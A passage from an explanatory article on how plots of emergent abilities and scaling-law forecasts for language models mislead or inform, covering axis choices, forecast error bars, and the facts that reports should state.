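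The few-shot scores should start to rise while the curve is between 5% and 95%. On GSM8K they start at about 15%. On CoLA they start before the curve reaches 5%, and on MMLU only after it passes 95%. CoLA and MMLU are the two main tests on which the interval missed. According to the caption, the distribution spikes near the true point on every task. It looks that way because a miss of 0.03 nats takes up only 3% of an axis one nat wide.

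### Each prediction against compute

The third kind of plot shows how far ahead the method can predict. The horizontal axis is again the reversed loss, and the vertical axis is training compute on a logarithmic scale. Each forecast is a horizontal bar whose height is the training compute of the strongest model used to make it, so lower bars are earlier forecasts. The bar covers the middle 90% of the sampled emergence points, with a circle at the median. A red cross marks a forecast that missed by more than 0.1 nats.

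The claimed lead is the vertical distance from the lowest bar without a cross up to the earliest post-emergence model, even if a bar in between has a cross. MMLU's lead of 4.3 times covers 63% of the distance between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOPs. The axis includes only the compute for pretraining the strongest model and leaves out finetuning, which took 189 runs on CoLA.

The circle and the cross refer to different numbers. Snell and colleagues base the cross on the best fit, which they don't draw. The circle therefore makes the main GSM8K forecast look late, although the best fit was slightly early.

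The plot also cuts off the worst failures. According to a footnote, some would lie far outside the axes, and the appendix has the full results. The labels on the loss axes run from about 2.3 to 1.5 nats. MMLU, CommonsenseQA and CoLA all emerge near 1.8, so any forecast for them that misses by more than half a nat is off the plot. Ten of the sixteen forecasts with checkpoints removed fail, and seven of those miss by more than half a nat. For the worst MMLU forecast, the 95th percentile of the sampled errors is 57 nats.

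The appendix table gives these errors without a sign, so it doesn't directly show whether the missing forecasts were early or late. An arrow at the edge of the plot for each one, with the signed error beside it, would show this and keep the axis short.

For the APPS programming forecast, Snell and colleagues add a plot with parameters on the axis. Its error bar shows the MCMC range, while the wider bootstrap range appears only in the appendix.

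### Other conventions

Wei and colleagues plot the score against training FLOPs on a logarithmic axis, with one dot per model and a dashed line for random guessing. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of emergence across several sciences, describes one of these plots but wrongly defines FLOPs as operations per second.

The dashed line makes it easy to see where scores are flat, but researchers still have to judge which scores are near it. Wei and colleagues, who sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by whether they were emergent, acknowledge that "near-random" is subjective. They labelled a task emergent only if two of them agreed.

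The lines between plotted points can span wide gaps. On MMLU, DeepMind's Gopher model with 7.1 billion parameters scores around chance, and the next Gopher model plotted, which has 280 billion parameters and used 43 times as much compute, scores far above chance. The real curve could turn upward anywhere between them. Wei and colleagues list the scale of the first model above chance as the scale of emergence, so their figures are upper limits. Snell and colleagues estimate the point where the curve turns upward, so the two kinds of emergence point aren't directly comparable.

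The choice of horizontal axis can also change which model family seems to be ahead. Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, used about as much compute as the largest Gopher but has a quarter of the parameters. The two rise above chance on MMLU at about the same point on a compute axis, but Chinchilla does so much earlier on a parameter axis. Wei and colleagues also plot MMLU against perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, a linear perplexity axis places strong models closer together. A drop in loss from 2.3 to 2.2 nats takes up twice as much width as a drop from 1.6 to 1.5.

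The *GPT-4 Technical Report* plots compute on a scale where GPT-4 is at 1 and a model with a thousandth of its compute is at 0.001. Readers can see directly how far ahead OpenAI was predicting. But OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's compute, so outsiders can't place their own models on this scale.

For programming, the report plots the mean logarithm of the pass rate on the vertical axis. A dotted line shows the power law that OpenAI fitted without GPT-4. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) plots a similar quantity for Pythia models on GSM8K, across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Its first figure is labelled a full fit, so the curves describe the plotted results rather than forecast them. Fitted and forecast curves look alike, so readers need the caption to distinguish them.

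### One jump on two axes

The description of emergence in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) assumes a plot with logarithmic compute. Some critics argue that the logarithmic axis creates the sudden rise. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) gives the example of a score that follows a straight line,

Y = 25 + 0.3X

Suppose a model's score rises linearly with its number of parameters, from 25.03 at 0.1 billion to 25.3 at 1 billion, 28 at 10 billion and 55 at 100 billion. The increase looks steady on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis, where the four models are evenly spaced, the score appears almost flat before rising sharply.

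Plots of real scores change appearance in the same way. The table uses the GPT-3 results on three-digit addition that Ganguli and colleagues reported. It gives each position as a fraction of the axis's width. The logarithmic axis starts at 125 million parameters and the linear axis at zero.

| Parameters | Score | Position on a logarithmic axis | Position on a linear axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | under 1% | 0% | 0.1% |
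| 2.7 billion | under 1% | 42% | 1.5% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 64% | 7.4% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 100% | 100% |

On the logarithmic axis, the line is flat for at least 42% of the width, rises gently to 13 billion parameters, and then becomes about six times as steep. On the linear axis, the flat part is too narrow to see, and the line is steepest below 13 billion parameters. After that it climbs steadily across 93% of the width, where there are no models.

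In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei answers the critics by replotting a similar arithmetic test on a linear axis. The sharp rise from 7 to 13 billion parameters remains, though it is harder to read. Wei also defends the logarithmic axis as the natural default because developers increase model size by multiples, as with Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Another objection is that the curve would look smooth with enough model sizes. Wei finds this reasonable in theory, but points out that readers still could not predict from the flat part when the rise will come.

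That answer also covers the straight-line example. A forecaster whose largest model has 1 billion parameters would see a score of 25.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The noise on a test of 1,500 questions is about four times that difference, so the forecaster couldn't detect the relationship even though it is a straight line.

The vertical axis matters as much. Suppose three models score 1%, 8% and 80%. The step from 1% to 8% is 9% of the total rise on a linear axis but 47% on a logarithmic one, so plotting the logarithm of the pass rate makes early progress easier to see. Wei suggests plotting the logarithm of the error rate instead, since many scores are zero and zero has no logarithm. The three error rates are 99%, 92% and 20%, so the first step is only 5% of the total change on that axis, and the same results look like a jump instead of steady progress.

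### What a report should state

A few facts would let readers check a forecast without relying on how the plot looks.

- The chance level and the number of questions. GPT-3 scored about 55% on the Word in Context development set, where guessing gives 50%, but Wei and colleagues note that this did not hold on the official test. One of the BIG-Bench tasks they plot has only 32 questions, so a single answer moves the score by three points. Finetuned models need a chance line of their own, since their floor is higher.
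- The number of seeds, with every run plotted. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to count, using hundreds of seeds, and picked out two. With the same data and settings, one seed gave a sudden jump as the networks grew and the other an almost straight line. Even a line that joins runs with the same seed means little, since a seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.
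- Which models went into the fit, which were held out, and what range of losses they cover. Lourie, Hu and Cho, who traced BoolQ's apparent lack of a trend to a narrow range of losses, advise researchers to confirm a scaling law in their own setting, with plots and standard checks on the fit, before relying on it.
- The tolerance, fixed beforehand. Six of Snell and colleagues' sixteen forecasts with checkpoints removed succeed at 0.1 nats. Only three would at 0.05, and eight would at 0.12. OpenAI registered its GPT-4 predictions in advance but gives no tolerance, and calls the results "very accurate".
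- The error in both nats and compute, or in model size if the amount of training text is fixed. The two intervals for APPS look similar in nats, but in parameters the top of the range is 2.1 times the bottom for one and 3.7 times for the other.
- All failures, with their size and direction. OpenAI plots its forecast for one of six groups of programming problems, and mentions its main miss, on the easiest group, only in the text. Lourie, Hu and Cho plot all 46 of their tasks, including the 28 that don't follow the expected line.
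- False alarms. Howe counted them by building networks that could not learn the skill, which is impractical for large models. Wei and colleagues' appendix offers a cheaper substitute: 45 BIG-Bench tasks, including sudoku and finding checkmate in one move, on which no model they examined beat chance. A forecaster could apply a method to the smaller models of that period and count how often it predicts a rise within the range where none occurred.
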